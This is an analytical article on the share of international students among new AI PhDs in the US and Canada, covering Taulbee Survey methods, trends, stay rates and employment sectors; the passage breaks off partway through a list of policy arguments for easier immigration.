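# The share of international students among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada

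## What the figure counts and how it is produced

International students earned 64.3% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2019, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*. People cite the figure in arguments about immigration because it suggests that most AI doctoral students at North American universities come from abroad. They also cite it in arguments about competition between countries in AI because these graduates need a visa to stay and can take their training elsewhere.

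The AI Index is an annual report on AI data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The web page for Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) lists the percentage among the main findings. The Computing Research Association, whose members are more than 200 university departments, laboratories and professional societies in North America, collected the underlying data through its Taulbee Survey. It runs this survey every fall for departments that grant doctorates in computing. The survey dates from 1974, according to the association's *The CRA Taulbee Survey*, and is named after Orrin Taulbee of the University of Pittsburgh, who ran it for its first decade.

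### From a spreadsheet to a percentage

The Computing Research Association sends its questionnaire to departments, colleges and schools, which it calls "units," that award PhDs in computer science, computer engineering or information (the study of how people organize and use data). A member of the unit's staff, not the graduates, fills in a spreadsheet with one row for each person who earned a PhD in the previous academic year. The association's *CRA Taulbee Survey* (2025) user manual lists columns for the field of the degree, gender, residency combined with race or ethnicity, the type and place of the graduate's job, and a primary and a secondary research specialty from a fixed list. The form itself, *Taulbee Main Survey (2025)* (2025), allows staff to enter "Unknown" "only as a last resort."

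The Computing Research Association pools the rows, publishes totals and keeps individual answers confidential. Its *Taulbee Survey 2025* states that results are reported only in aggregate and anonymously. The 64.3% cannot be checked from the association's 2019 doctoral tables, which break down residency by field, and specialty by type of job, but not residency by specialty. The calculation requires the underlying records, which include each graduate's residency and specialty. Stuart Zweben and Betsy Bizot, who wrote the association's 2019 survey report, also prepared the AI Index's appendix on the Taulbee data. The AI Index used these data to publish the international share, which is the percentage of graduates specializing in AI who were international students.

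For the academic year 2018–19, which is what "2019" means here, the Computing Research Association (2020) counted 1,860 doctorates in all three fields, nearly 17% of them in AI and machine learning. That is only a little over 300 graduates, so each percentage point of the international share is about three people. Canadian units awarded only 81 of the 1,860 doctorates, so "North America" in the AI Index's chart is very nearly the United States. The association allows five years between entry and graduation when it charts the doctoral pipeline, so a typical 2019 graduate enrolled around 2014, under the admissions and visa conditions of that time.

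### Who counts as international, and who counts as AI

In this survey, an international student is someone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the country of study. The questions about PhD applicants use the categories "International Students" and "Domestic Students (citizen/permanent resident)." The questions about enrolled students use "Nonresident" and "Resident," and the older tables use "Nonresident Alien." A graduate who arrived in the US on a student visa but got a green card, which grants permanent residence, before the unit filled in its spreadsheet is therefore counted as domestic. Because the international share is based on immigration status, a count of graduates born abroad would be higher.

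A new AI PhD is a graduate of a computer science, computer engineering or information unit whose specialty is artificial intelligence. Until 2007, units reported AI and robotics together. AI has had its own entry on the list since 2008, and in 2016 the association made clear to units that AI includes machine learning. Robotics and vision form a separate specialty, although much of computer vision is ordinarily considered machine learning. The AI Index treated both specialties as directly related to AI when it charted the growth of the field, but its figures on new AI PhDs leave out robotics and vision. The association's counts confirm this, because the 65.7% of new AI PhDs that the AI Index put in industry jobs is exactly 180 of the 274 graduates in the AI and machine learning column of the 2019 employment table. Among computer science PhDs in the United States that year, 22.8% specialized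 in AI and machine learning and 7.3% in robotics and vision, so adding the second group would enlarge the first by about a third.

The survey also leaves out some AI researchers entirely. The definition guide for the Computing Research Association's *CRA Taulbee Survey* (2025) excludes fields such as electrical engineering. A department with a combined name, such as "Electrical and Computer Engineering" or "Math and Computer Science," may count a doctoral student only if the dissertation falls clearly within computing. The survey omits someone who writes a thesis on neural networks in a statistics department, or a signal processing specialist who trains speech models in an electrical engineering department. Graduates with AI in their degree title can also be missed, because some universities run their AI doctoral program outside the computing department. The association has to ask each unit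 whether its numbers include students in such programs.

Units also left the specialty unknown for about one in five of the 2019 doctorates in the survey. That is some 370 people, more than the number recorded under AI, and some of them probably worked on AI. The published tables don't show whether the share of international students is higher or lower among them.

### Which units answer

The survey is voluntary, and its coverage has shrunk. In 2004, 83% of units answered. For 2019, the year of the 64.3%, the rate was 65%, with 181 answers from 278 units. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* gives the later history:

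| Survey year | Units invited | Units that answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 279 | 179 | 64% |
| 2021 | 282 | 171 | 61% |
| 2022 | 297 | 182 | 61% |
| 2023 | 314 | 176 | 56% |
| 2024 | 314 | 157 | 50% |
| 2025 | 226 | 141 | 62% |

The response rate rose in 2025 only because the association invited 88 fewer units. The number of responses fell from 157 to 141, which would be a response rate of 45% if measured against the 314 units invited in 2024. The shorter list coincided with a new pre-registration step, in which units had to confirm that they would take part before they received the survey.

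Coverage also differs by type of unit. In 2025, 68% of the invited US computer science units responded, but only 2 of 15 computer engineering units and 8 of 19 Canadian units did. These rates are approximate because, as the Computing Research Association's *2020 Taulbee Survey* (2021) explains, some units send partial data and some universities send one joint response for several departments.

A low response rate distorts comparisons between years more than it distorts a single year's percentage, because the set of responding units changes from year to year. In the 2019 survey, for example, US computer science units reported 1,701 PhDs in all computing fields, 11.8% more than the 1,521 reported the year before. Among units that responded in both years, the increase was 6.9%, so much of the apparent growth came from a change in which units responded.

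The international share can also change depending on which universities respond to the survey. In fall 2019, 63.2% of new doctoral students in public US computer science units came from outside North America, compared with 57.8% in private units and 61.7% across both groups. If every private unit had skipped the survey, the combined figure would have been 1.5 percentage points higher, even with no change in enrollment.

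To deal with this, the association changed its method in the 2025 report. Most of its trend charts now use a fixed cohort of units that answered the relevant questions in every year from 2020 to 2025. For doctoral programs, the cohort has 63 units. Since no unit enters or leaves, any change within the cohort reflects what happened at those universities. But the cohort is less representative of the whole field. Units with 25 or fewer faculty members make up 16% of all respondents in 2025 but 6% of the cohort, while units with more than 100 make up 15% of respondents and 24% of the cohort. For demographic charts, the association requires a unit to have reported gender in every year, but not residency, so the number of graduates with unknown residency can still vary from year to year.

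### Graduates of unknown residency

The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* chapter for 2025 covers 1,909 computer science doctorates in all specialties, from all units that responded. Of these graduates, 962 were nonresidents and 537 were residents. The units gave no residency for the remaining 410, more than a fifth of the total, so the international share now depends on how those graduates are counted.

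The chapter gives two percentages for nonresidents, both calculated correctly: 50.4%, which is 962 divided by all 1,909 doctorates, and 64.2%, which is 962 divided by the 1,499 graduates of known residency. Using 50.4% as the international share assumes that all 410 graduates of unknown residency were citizens or permanent residents, while using 64.2% assumes that they divide between residents and nonresidents in the same proportion as the others. If all 410 were nonresidents, the share would be 1,372 out of 1,909, or 71.9%. The true share is therefore between 50.4% and 71.9%, and the range cannot be narrowed from the tables alone.

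The chapter's text conflicts with its table. The text assigns 8.7% of the doctorates to residents of unknown race or ethnicity and 41% to residents whose race or ethnicity the units knew, which leaves no share for the 410 graduates of unknown residency. In the table, 8.7% is the share of Asian residents, and all residents together make up 28.1%. The table is the one to use because its figures add up, unlike those in the text.

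The 64.2% figure may be too high. The residency and race codes listed in the user manual include none for a resident of unknown race. The list must be incomplete, since it also lacks "Nonresident," and units reported 962 nonresident graduates. But the 2025 degree tables show no residents of unknown race in any of the three fields, whereas units reported 60 such graduates in 2019. The 2025 enrollment form does have a row for them, and units placed 734 computer science students there, about 15% of all resident students. Staff who knew that a graduate was a resident, but not the graduate's race, may have had to count that person among graduates of unknown residency. If 15% of resident graduates were misplaced this way, counting them as residents would lower the share among graduates of known residency to about 60%.

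Units knew more about their graduates in 2019, when residency was missing for 129 of 1,649 computer science doctorates. The two years make an awkward pair:

| Computer science doctorates | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonresidents as a share of all | 54.9% | 50.4% |
| Nonresidents as a share of known residency | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| Share if every unknown were a nonresident | 62.8% | 71.9% |

Between the two surveys, the international share fell by about four and a half points on one measure and rose by about as much on another. An old figure can be compared with a new one only if both use the same denominator.

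The AI Index does not state the denominator for the 64.3%. It most likely excludes graduates of unknown residency, although the chart's label, "% of Total New AI PhDs," would include them if taken literally. The AI Index printed comparison figures beside the AI share, giving international shares of 59.6% for computer science, 63.4% for computer engineering and 29.5% for information. The association's 2019 counts reproduce all three when graduates of unknown residency are excluded (906 of 1,520, 59 of 93 and 26 of 88). The AI share may still have been calculated differently, because the AI Index kept unknowns in its chart of where international graduates found work.

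The 64.3% figure may exclude graduates whose residency is unknown. If it does, and if residency was missing for AI graduates about as often as for computer science graduates in general (7.8% in 2019), then international students made up between roughly 59% and 67% of all new AI PhDs that year.

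## How the share has changed since 2010

The international share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose from less than 40% in 2010 to about 60% in 2018. It reached 64.3% in 2019 and fell to 60.5% in 2020. The AI Index has not published the figure for any later year. Its newer editions give percentages for larger groups of graduates, which are often mistaken for updates of this figure.

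### AI PhDs from 2010 to 2020

The share rose from below 40% in 2010 to above 60% in 2018, according to *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019). The AI Index reported 64.3% for 2019, a rise of 4.3 percentage points, which implies 60.0% for 2018. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) gave 60.5% for 2020. The 2021 and 2022 editions chart every year since 2010 but label only the last point, so readers can only estimate the earlier values.

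Computer science as a whole also became more international. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, international students earned 45.8% of computer science PhDs in 2010 and 59.6% in 2019. The international share in AI was about six percentage points or more below the share in computer science in 2010, and almost five points above it in 2019.

Some of the rise in the AI share may come from the 2016 clarification that the specialty includes machine learning. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) shows that the number of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry, academia or government rose from 123 in 2015 to 201 in 2016, a 63% increase, while the total number of computing doctorates grew by only 6%. Units had probably been listing some machine learning graduates under other specialties and now moved them to AI. If those graduates were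 more often international than the rest, the AI share would have gone up without any change in who was earning doctorates. But relabeling can't explain the rise of almost 14 points across computer science between 2010 and 2019, because moving a graduate from one specialty to another leaves the total the same. A large part of the increase in the AI share is therefore probably real.

### The fall from 2019 to 2020

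The 3.8-point fall between 2019 and 2020 amounts to about ten people, based on the 274 new AI PhDs in the AI Index's employment charts for 2019 and the 254 in those for 2020.

Other percentages in the 2022 edition make it possible to estimate the number of graduates. The AI Index divides the resident AI PhDs of 2020 by race and ethnicity, with 50.86% white, 30.17% Asian, 6.90% Hispanic, and smaller shares for other groups, the lowest being 0.86%. The only plausible total that produces all of these percentages is 116 people. If those 116 residents were the other 39.5% of graduates, there were 178 international students among 294 graduates. The percentages in a separate chart of where international graduates found jobs also fit a total of 178. A share of 64.3%, unchanged from before, would have required 189 international students, 11 more than this estimate.

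In a group this small, the share can change by several points through chance alone. If every new AI PhD in both years had the same 62% probability of being an international student, the difference between the two years' shares would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points. A gap of 3.8 points or more would then appear about one time in three. Changes in which units answer the survey add more random variation. The 4.3-point rise from 2018 to 2019 is equally weak evidence of a trend. The rise between 2010 and 2018 is stronger evidence because, at 20 points or more, it is over four times the standard deviation for groups of that size.

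In 2020, the international share fell among new AI PhDs but apparently rose across computing as a whole. The AI Index puts the share for all computing PhDs that year at 65.1%. (The text gives the year as 2022, which must be a slip, since the data end in 2020.) For 2019, the Computing Research Association's counts for computer science, computer engineering and information together give 58.3%, leaving out graduates of unknown residency. If the AI Index calculated its figure in the same way, the share for all computing rose by almost seven points while the share for AI fell by almost four, and AI went from being more international than computing as a whole to being less so. It would be unwise to base an explanation on AI's relative position in either year.

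Most 2020 graduates had started around 2014 or 2015, so the pandemic and visa decisions made after 2015 could not have affected who entered with them. But the pandemic could have affected who finished on time. The AI Index suggests it as a reason why US computer science units had slightly fewer AI graduates in 2020 (277) than in 2019 (286).

The editions disagree about the size of AI as well. AI accounted for 21.0% of new computer science PhDs in 2020 according to the 2022 edition, but only 14.9% according to the AI Index a year later. The number of AI graduates is similar in both cases. The first percentage is 277 graduates out of about 1,320, and the second works out to about 298 out of 1,997. What differs is the total. The 21.0% covers only computer science units in the United States, whereas the 1,997 includes Canadian units and, it seems, computer engineering and information. (The AI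 Index labels this series "CS," but its value for 2019, 1,860, is the Computing Research Association's total for all three fields.)

Graduates of unknown specialty probably account for most of the remaining gap. The 2019 figure of 22.8% for AI implies a total of about 1,250 graduates, but the same US units awarded 1,701 doctorates. The lower percentage is best read as a minimum, because it is calculated as if no graduate of unknown specialty worked on AI. The higher one is calculated as if AI were as common among these graduates as among everyone else.

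### What the AI Index published instead

Starting with its 2023 edition, the AI Index gave the international share for all computer science PhDs instead of for AI PhDs. The diversity chapter of that edition divides new AI PhDs by gender only. The AI Index put the international share of computer science PhDs at 68.6% in 2021 and 65.9% in 2022.

The AI Index also changed its source in 2025, switching to IPEDS, the US government's mandatory survey of colleges, which counts degrees by field and residency. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) states that nonresidents earned 60% of computing PhDs in the United States in 2023. The AI Index (2026) then replaced computing with a list of "AI-relevant" majors from a January 2025 White House report. Nonresidents earned 55% of the software-related PhDs on that list in 2024 and 56% of the hardware-related ones.

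| Degree year | International share | Graduates covered | Approximate number | Data | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | under 40% | AI, US and Canada | 170 | Taulbee | Perrault and colleagues |
| 2018 | 60% | AI, US and Canada | 260 | Taulbee | Perrault and colleagues |
| 2019 | 64.3% | AI, US and Canada | 270 | Taulbee | AI Index, 2021 |
| 2020 | 60.5% | AI, US and Canada | 250 | Taulbee | AI Index, 2022 |
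| 2010 | 45.8% | Computer science, US and Canada | 1,770 | Taulbee | AI Index, 2023 |
| 2021 | 68.6% | Computer science, US and Canada | 1,890 | Taulbee | AI Index, 2023 |
| 2022 | 65.9% | Computer science, US and Canada | 2,110 | Taulbee | AI Index, 2024 |
| 2023 | 60% | Computing, US | 2,540 | IPEDS | AI Index, 2025 |
| 2024 | 55% | AI software-related majors, US | 6,030 | IPEDS | AI Index, 2026 |
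| 2024 | 56% | AI hardware-related majors, US | 9,550 | IPEDS | AI Index, 2026 |

The table's counts of AI graduates come from the employment charts, which seem to leave out about 40 people a year whose jobs the units did not know.

The most recent figures cover different populations, so the changes between them are not evidence about AI PhDs. The reported share rises by eight points between 2020 and 2021 because the 2020 figure covers fewer than 300 AI graduates, while the 2021 figure covers about 1,900 graduates in every branch of computing. The share then falls by almost 14 points by 2024, largely because the population changes twice more. The software-related group alone contains about 3,300 nonresidents, which is more than the total number of people who earned a computing doctorate of any kind in the 2022 Taulbee data.

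The two sources also define a field differently. The Taulbee Survey uses research specialty, while IPEDS uses the program that awarded the degree. Few universities have a separate doctoral program in AI, and most put their AI students under general computer science. IPEDS has had a code for AI degrees since 2016, but the AI Index lists only 33 PhDs under it for 2023, of which Carnegie Mellon University awarded 28, Capitol Technology University four and the University of Pittsburgh one. In the same year, the Taulbee Survey recorded 388 new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry, academia or government.

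To get around this, the AI Index included a much wider range of fields in 2026. Its software list includes computer programming and applied mathematics, and its hardware list includes electrical engineering, industrial engineering and condensed matter physics. Many people with doctorates in these subjects never work on AI. No university can decline to answer IPEDS, which removes the largest weakness of the Taulbee Survey. But the resulting complete count covers 15,600 people in loosely related fields, so it can't replace a partial count of a few hundred AI specialists.

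The AI Index still uses Taulbee data to chart the jobs of new AI PhDs, so it could continue the older series. Those charts imply 459 graduates in 2024, compared with 254 in 2020. The last published share for AI therefore dates from when the field produced little more than half as many PhDs as it does now, and students who have joined since may come from different places.

### The students who will graduate around 2030

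A doctorate usually takes five or six years, so today's new students are a rough guide to who will graduate around 2030, though the time varies considerably from person to person. In the fixed cohort of 63 units that the Computing Research Association uses for its doctoral trends, about 1,230 people entered computer science PhD programs in 2020 and 1,351 earned the degree in 2025, so some of those graduates must have started in other years.

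Those 1,351 doctorates were a record, up from 1,164 in 2024 and 897 in 2020. But the number of new computer science doctoral students in the cohort fell by 15% in 2025, from about 1,700 to 1,446, which was 15.6% below the 2021 peak of 1,714. A broader comparison by the Computing Research Association, covering all three computing fields at 119 units, shows a similar fall of 12.8%, from 3,419 new students to 2,982.

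The association suggests that the number of doctorates may be at or near its peak. By its figures, the number could stay at about this level for several more years, because the classes that entered in 2021 and 2024 were both much larger than the one that entered in 2020. The smaller class that entered in 2025 will not have its main effect on the number until about 2030.

The number of new students dropped even though applications increased. Between 2022 and 2025, international applications to the cohort's doctoral programs rose by 87.9% and domestic applications by 44.4%. These are most likely counts of applications rather than people, so someone who applies to ten departments is counted ten times. Part of the growth may come from people applying to more universities than they used to.

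International students make up a smaller proportion at each later stage of the 2025 data:

| Stage in 2025 | International | Domestic | International share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, fixed cohort | 29,071 | 6,419 | 81.9% |
| Offers of admission, all computing fields | 4,245 | 1,710 | 71.3% |
| New computer science students | 1,798 | 780 | 69.7% |
| All computer science doctoral students | 9,714 | 4,930 | 66.3% |
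| New computer science PhDs | 962 | 537 | 64.2% |

The shares in the last three rows leave out people of unknown residency. Units didn't know the residency of 225 of the 2,803 new computer science students, so the true share is between 64.1% and 72.2%. The association also prints 73.4% for this group, which is too high because the denominator leaves out 128 residents whose race the units didn't know.

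In these figures, international students make up a larger share of new students than of new graduates. One possible reason is that universities now admit a larger proportion of international students than they did five or six years ago. The 61.7% share among new students in US computer science units in fall 2019 suggests this, although the question was slightly different. Some students who arrive on a visa may also become permanent residents before they graduate and then be counted as domestic. International students may also drop out more often. The 2025 totals cannot separate these effects because they compare different groups of people in one year rather than following one group over time.

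If nonresidents and other students who entered in 2025 finish at equal rates and keep their present status, nonresidents will earn between 64% and 72% of computer science PhDs around 2030, which is about the same as today's share or higher. The share would be lower if some of them become permanent residents. The AI share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to the mid-70s. This range is wider because the AI share was almost five points above that of computer science in 2019 and almost five points below that of all computing in 2020.

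The AI Index expects the number of nonresident graduates to decline in the coming years, because the US government has revoked student visas and discouraged international enrollment. The smaller class of 2025 makes a lower number plausible. But the share would fall only if international enrollment shrank faster than domestic enrollment, and the 2025 class shows no clear sign of that.

Before 2030, students in the 2025 class could still lose their visas, leave for other countries or take industry jobs without finishing. The international share of new PhDs also depends heavily on students from China and India, who made up 5,130 and 2,760 of the 13,070 international students in US computer science doctoral programs in 2022, according to the AI Index. The enrollment figures also don't show who will specialize in AI, because the survey's data on specialties cover only graduates.

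## Where the graduates go

Most international students who earn an AI PhD at a US university take their first job in the United States, and most are still in the country five years later. The Taulbee Survey covers first jobs, while career histories and a federal survey of people with doctorates cover later years.

### First jobs

Of the international students who earned AI PhDs in the United States in 2019, 81.8% took jobs in the country and 8.6% took jobs abroad, according to the AI Index. The location of the other 9.6% was unknown. For 2020, the shares were 74.2% in the country, 14.0% abroad and 11.8% unknown. Among graduates whose location was known, about 90% of the 2019 group and 84% of the 2020 group stayed. The true rate for 2020 could be as low as 74%, if everyone whose location was unknown left, or as high as 86%, if they all stayed.

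The 2022 edition gives the 14.0% as a share of all new AI PhDs in the text, but as a share of new international AI PhDs in the chart. The chart must be right, because its three percentages add up to 100% without including residents.

Only about 25 international graduates went abroad in 2020, compared with 16 or 17 in 2019. If the probability of leaving had been the same in both years, a gap this large would still appear about one time in twelve. The class of 2020 also looked for work as the pandemic began, so the change may not have lasted.

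AI graduates stayed at about the same rate as other computing graduates. Among all international students who earned computing PhDs in a known specialty in 2019, 77.9% stayed and 10.4% took jobs elsewhere. Excluding graduates whose destinations were unknown, 88% stayed.

The Computing Research Association has newer figures, but they combine all computing PhDs, including citizens. In 2025, US academic units knew where 1,472 of their 2,093 graduates had gone. Of these, 1,368 (92.9%) took jobs in the United States. (The accompanying text gives 93.5%, but its percentages add up to more than 100%.) The other 104 included 23 who went to China, 20 to the European Union, 12 to Canada and 4 to India.

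A rough calculation shows what this suggests for international graduates:

1. Nonresidents earned 1,127 of the 1,774 computing PhDs for which units knew the graduate's residency in 2025, or 63.5%. (This includes a small number of degrees from Canadian units.)
2. If the same percentage applies to the 1,472 graduates of known location, about 935 of them were international students.
3. If all 104 people who left were international students, about 11% of international graduates left and 89% stayed.

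Some of the 104 were probably citizens or permanent residents. In 2020, the AI Index counted 32 new AI PhDs who went abroad, and only about 25 of them seem to have been international students. If the proportion was the same in 2025, about 9% of international graduates would have left.

The 621 graduates whose locations are unknown are a bigger problem. They make up 30% of the total and outnumber those known to have left by six to one. If departments lose touch more easily with people who move abroad, the real share leaving is higher than 11%.

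Canada keeps a smaller share of its graduates. Canadian units knew the location of 73 of their 140 new PhDs in 2025. Of those 73, 36 stayed in Canada, 21 went to the United States and 10 went to the European Union. These figures also combine citizens and international students, so some of the 21 may be Canadians. A stay rate for "North America" would count all 21 as having stayed.

### Five and ten years after the degree

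A first job in the United States is weak evidence that someone will settle there, since graduates in science and engineering can work for up to three years on a student visa. Measuring how many stay long term requires finding the same graduates, or at least the same graduating classes, years later.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of US universities. About 90% of the international graduates took a job in the United States after graduating, and more than 80% stayed at least five years.

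Remco Zwetsloot, who led the research, wrote in Good Authority, a political science website, that the rate right after graduation was about the same for the classes of 2014 and 2018. The data end five years after the degree, so the five-year figure covers only people who finished their PhDs around 2014 or before.

In the CSET data, stay rates were above 90% for graduates from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and around 75% for Europeans. The five-year rate for Chinese graduates was 91%. Most of the graduates who left went to US allies and partners such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, and fewer than one in five went to China.

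Federal data cover more people and a longer period but do not separate out AI. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) uses the National Science Foundation's Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which asked a sample of 124,580 people with US doctorates about their situation in February 2017. Of more than 178,000 international students who earned PhDs in science, technology, engineering or mathematics between 2000 and 2015, about 77% were then living in the United States, compared with 76% of those in computer science and mathematics.

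These rates measure where members of many graduating classes were on one date, so someone who left for five years and came back before 2017 counts as having stayed. The economy also affected the rates, as graduates left at higher rates after the dot-com crash and the 2008 recession. Most Chinese and Indian graduates who left did so soon after the degree, while those from other countries left more gradually. First-job data are therefore more informative about the long-term choices of Chinese and Indian graduates than about those of Europeans.

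Corrigan and colleagues found that 70% of roughly 80,000 international students who graduated between 2000 and 2007 had become permanent residents or citizens by 2017.

The newest results from the same survey show where graduates lived in February 2023. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US agency that runs the survey, limits its stay rates to people who held temporary visas when they graduated. The percentages in the table come from NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026). The rows for countries and regions cover all of science and engineering, including the social sciences.

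| Group | In the US about 5 years after the degree (2017–19 graduates) | In the US about 10 years after the degree (2012–14 graduates) |
|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 73% | 68% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences | 75% | 76% |
| Iran | 97% | 96% |
| India | 86% | 75% |
| China, including Hong Kong and Macau | 83% | 85% |
| Taiwan | 68% | 66% |
| Europe | 63% | 57% |
| Canada | 59% | 62% |
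| Turkey | 53% | 50% |
| South Korea | 50% | 45% |

The two columns cover different people, so subtracting one rate from the other does not give the share who left between the fifth and tenth years. This is also why the ten-year rate for China can be higher than the five-year rate.

The rates for single fields are also unstable. Two years earlier, NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024) gave computer and mathematical sciences a five-year rate of 79% and a ten-year rate of 63%. The later ten-year rate is 13 points higher, though the classes are only two years apart. Sampling error or uneven response probably explains much of that difference, and may also explain the four-point fall in the five-year rate.

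The federal five-year rate of 75% is lower than CSET's figure of more than 80% for AI, perhaps partly because it includes mathematicians and statisticians, who are less likely to plan on staying. In NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026), 81.1% of computer and information science PhD graduates from 2020 to 2023 planned to stay, compared with 73.9% in mathematics and statistics. It is harder to explain why Taiwan's stay rate was above 90% among CSET's AI graduates but is 68% in the federal data. One possible reason is that CSET had few Taiwanese graduates in its sample.

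Stay rates differ by country, so the overall rate depends on where students come from. Chinese and Indian students, who make up most of the international students in US computer science doctoral programs, stay at high rates. If South Koreans and Europeans took some of their places, the overall rate would fall even if each group's rate did not change.

Data on graduates' plans are more recent than data on where they live, and they show no general drop in the share intending to stay up to 2024. Across all fields, 75.8% of people with temporary visas who earned doctorates in 2024 intended to stay in the United States, compared with 76.2% a year earlier, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay* (2025). In science and engineering, the share of Chinese graduates who planned to stay fell from 82.7% for the classes of 2012–15 to 78.7% for those of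 2020–23, while the share of Indian graduates rose from 86.0% to 88.4%.

Graduates' plans to stay predict whether they remain better for some nationalities than for others. Among Chinese students who graduated between 2016 and 2019, 81.8% planned to stay, and 83% of the 2017–19 graduates were in the country in 2023. For South Koreans, the figures were 67.5% and 50%.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) also found that few leading AI researchers had gone back to China. The study started from a sample of 675 authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, one of the main AI conferences. Of them, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

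This group is not a sample of new PhDs, because it includes people who were already established in 2019 and everyone in it had a paper at a conference that accepts about one submission in five. But unlike the CSET career data, it covers the years when relations between the two countries worsened.

The number of graduates who leave can also understate their importance. One of the ten who moved to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and returned in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Two others took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

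Sheehan and Zhuang are more concerned about the number of new arrivals. Between NeurIPS 2019 and NeurIPS 2022, the share of sampled authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the US share fell from 59% to 42%. More Chinese researchers seem to be staying in China from the start, which stay rates don't measure because they cover only people who came to the United States.

### Physics graduates of 2025

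In physics, the share of new PhDs leaving the United States rose sharply in 2025. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports results from the American Institute of Physics, which contacts new physics PhDs in the winter after they graduate and asks their advisers about those who do not reply. Among graduates who were not US citizens, the share who had left the country rose from 16% for the class of 2023–24 to 29% for the class of 2024–25, the largest one-year increase in about 30 years of data. Among US citizens, the share rose from about 5% to almost 12% in two years.

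The survey had no question about why people left. Mulvey is certain that changes to science funding and visa policy played a part. Dan Gross, a professor of business administration at Duke University, was more cautious in Zhang (2026), *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate*. He noted that the share leaving had been nearly as high before, and he wanted another year or two of data.

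Computing has shown no sign of a similar jump so far. In the 2025 Taulbee figures, which cover the same academic year, an estimated 11% of international graduates left, close to the 12% for 2019. At the physics rate of 29%, about 270 of the estimated 935 international graduates would have gone abroad, but units knew of only 104 people who left. For the physics rate to hold across the whole computing class, almost half of the 621 graduates of unknown location would have to be international students who left. That is possible but unlikely, because only 7% of graduates of known location went abroad.

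The two fields also have different job markets. More than 60% of new computing PhDs go into industry, while physicists probably rely more on research posts that depend on federal grants. Cuts to science funding would therefore push more physicists than AI graduates to leave. Visa restrictions, however, apply to both groups. The Taulbee Survey collects its data in the fall, so it may miss people who left over the winter. The physics result is a reason to watch the next Taulbee figures, but it can't be used as an estimate for AI.

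### Industry, academia and government

The AI Index reports the sectors in which new AI PhDs find work for all graduates together, without separating international students from residents. Its 2026 edition gives these counts for the United States and Canada:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 72% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
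| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The AI Index gives two industry shares for 2024. The 288 graduates who went into industry are 65% of those in the three sectors, but 62.75% of a wider total of 459, which also includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Both figures in the fall from 77% to 65% use the narrower total, so comparing 77% with 62.75% would exaggerate the fall.

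Changes in shares of the wider total can also mislead. In 2020, the industry share of that total fell from 65.7% to 60.2%, but the industry share of the three sectors combined fell by only about two points. The wider total was 35 people larger than the three sectors combined and probably included the 32 new AI PhDs who had gone abroad.

The number of new AI PhDs going into industry stayed almost level after 2022, while the total number of graduates grew and most of the additional graduates went to universities. Between 2022 and 2024, the number entering academia rose by 66, compared with 8 for industry and 6 for government. The AI Index attributes all of the growth to academia, which is a slight overstatement, and argues that the figures challenge the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. But its academic category does not separate professorships from temporary research posts, so some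 of these graduates may have taken a university post while waiting for a better offer from a company.

The data for computing as a whole fit that explanation. In the Computing Research Association's fixed cohort, industry's share of US-trained PhDs with known employment fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then recovered to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share peaked at 40.1% in 2024 and dropped to 33.1% in 2025. Because the shift affected all of computing and largely reversed within a year, it looks more like the result of a weak hiring market than of a lasting preference for university work. AI PhDs may also have moved back toward industry in 2025, but the AI Index's figures stop at 2024.

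No source breaks down the split between industry and academia for new AI PhDs by residency, though the Computing Research Association could calculate it from its records. The closest figures come from CSET, which found that among AI PhDs who went into the private sector, more than 40% of domestic graduates worked at small companies, compared with less than 20% of international graduates. CSET attributes the difference to immigration obstacles, including the cost to startups of sponsoring visas.

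NAFSA, an association for international education, reports that 45% of international doctoral students in engineering and computer science found a research faculty job very attractive when they began their PhDs, compared with 28% of domestic students. If those preferences lasted until graduation, international students would be more likely than domestic students to go into academia. But students' goals can change over five or six years, and visa rules and pay also affect which jobs they take.

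## What the figure is used to argue

Supporters of different policies cite the large international share of AI PhDs. Some conclude that the United States should make it easier for these graduates to stay, others that it should screen or limit them, and others that it should train more Americans. None of these conclusions follows from the share alone, because it does not show what graduates do after the degree or who would fill the places if international students did not come.

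### Easier visas and green cards

CSET set out the case for easier immigration in its 2019 report. In outline:

1. AI leadership depends on talent, and about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programs at US universities are international.
2. Most international students who earn an AI PhD stay in the country.
3. Immigration obstacles are growing, and other countries are recruiting the same people.
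4. The United States should therefore change its immigration rules to keep them.

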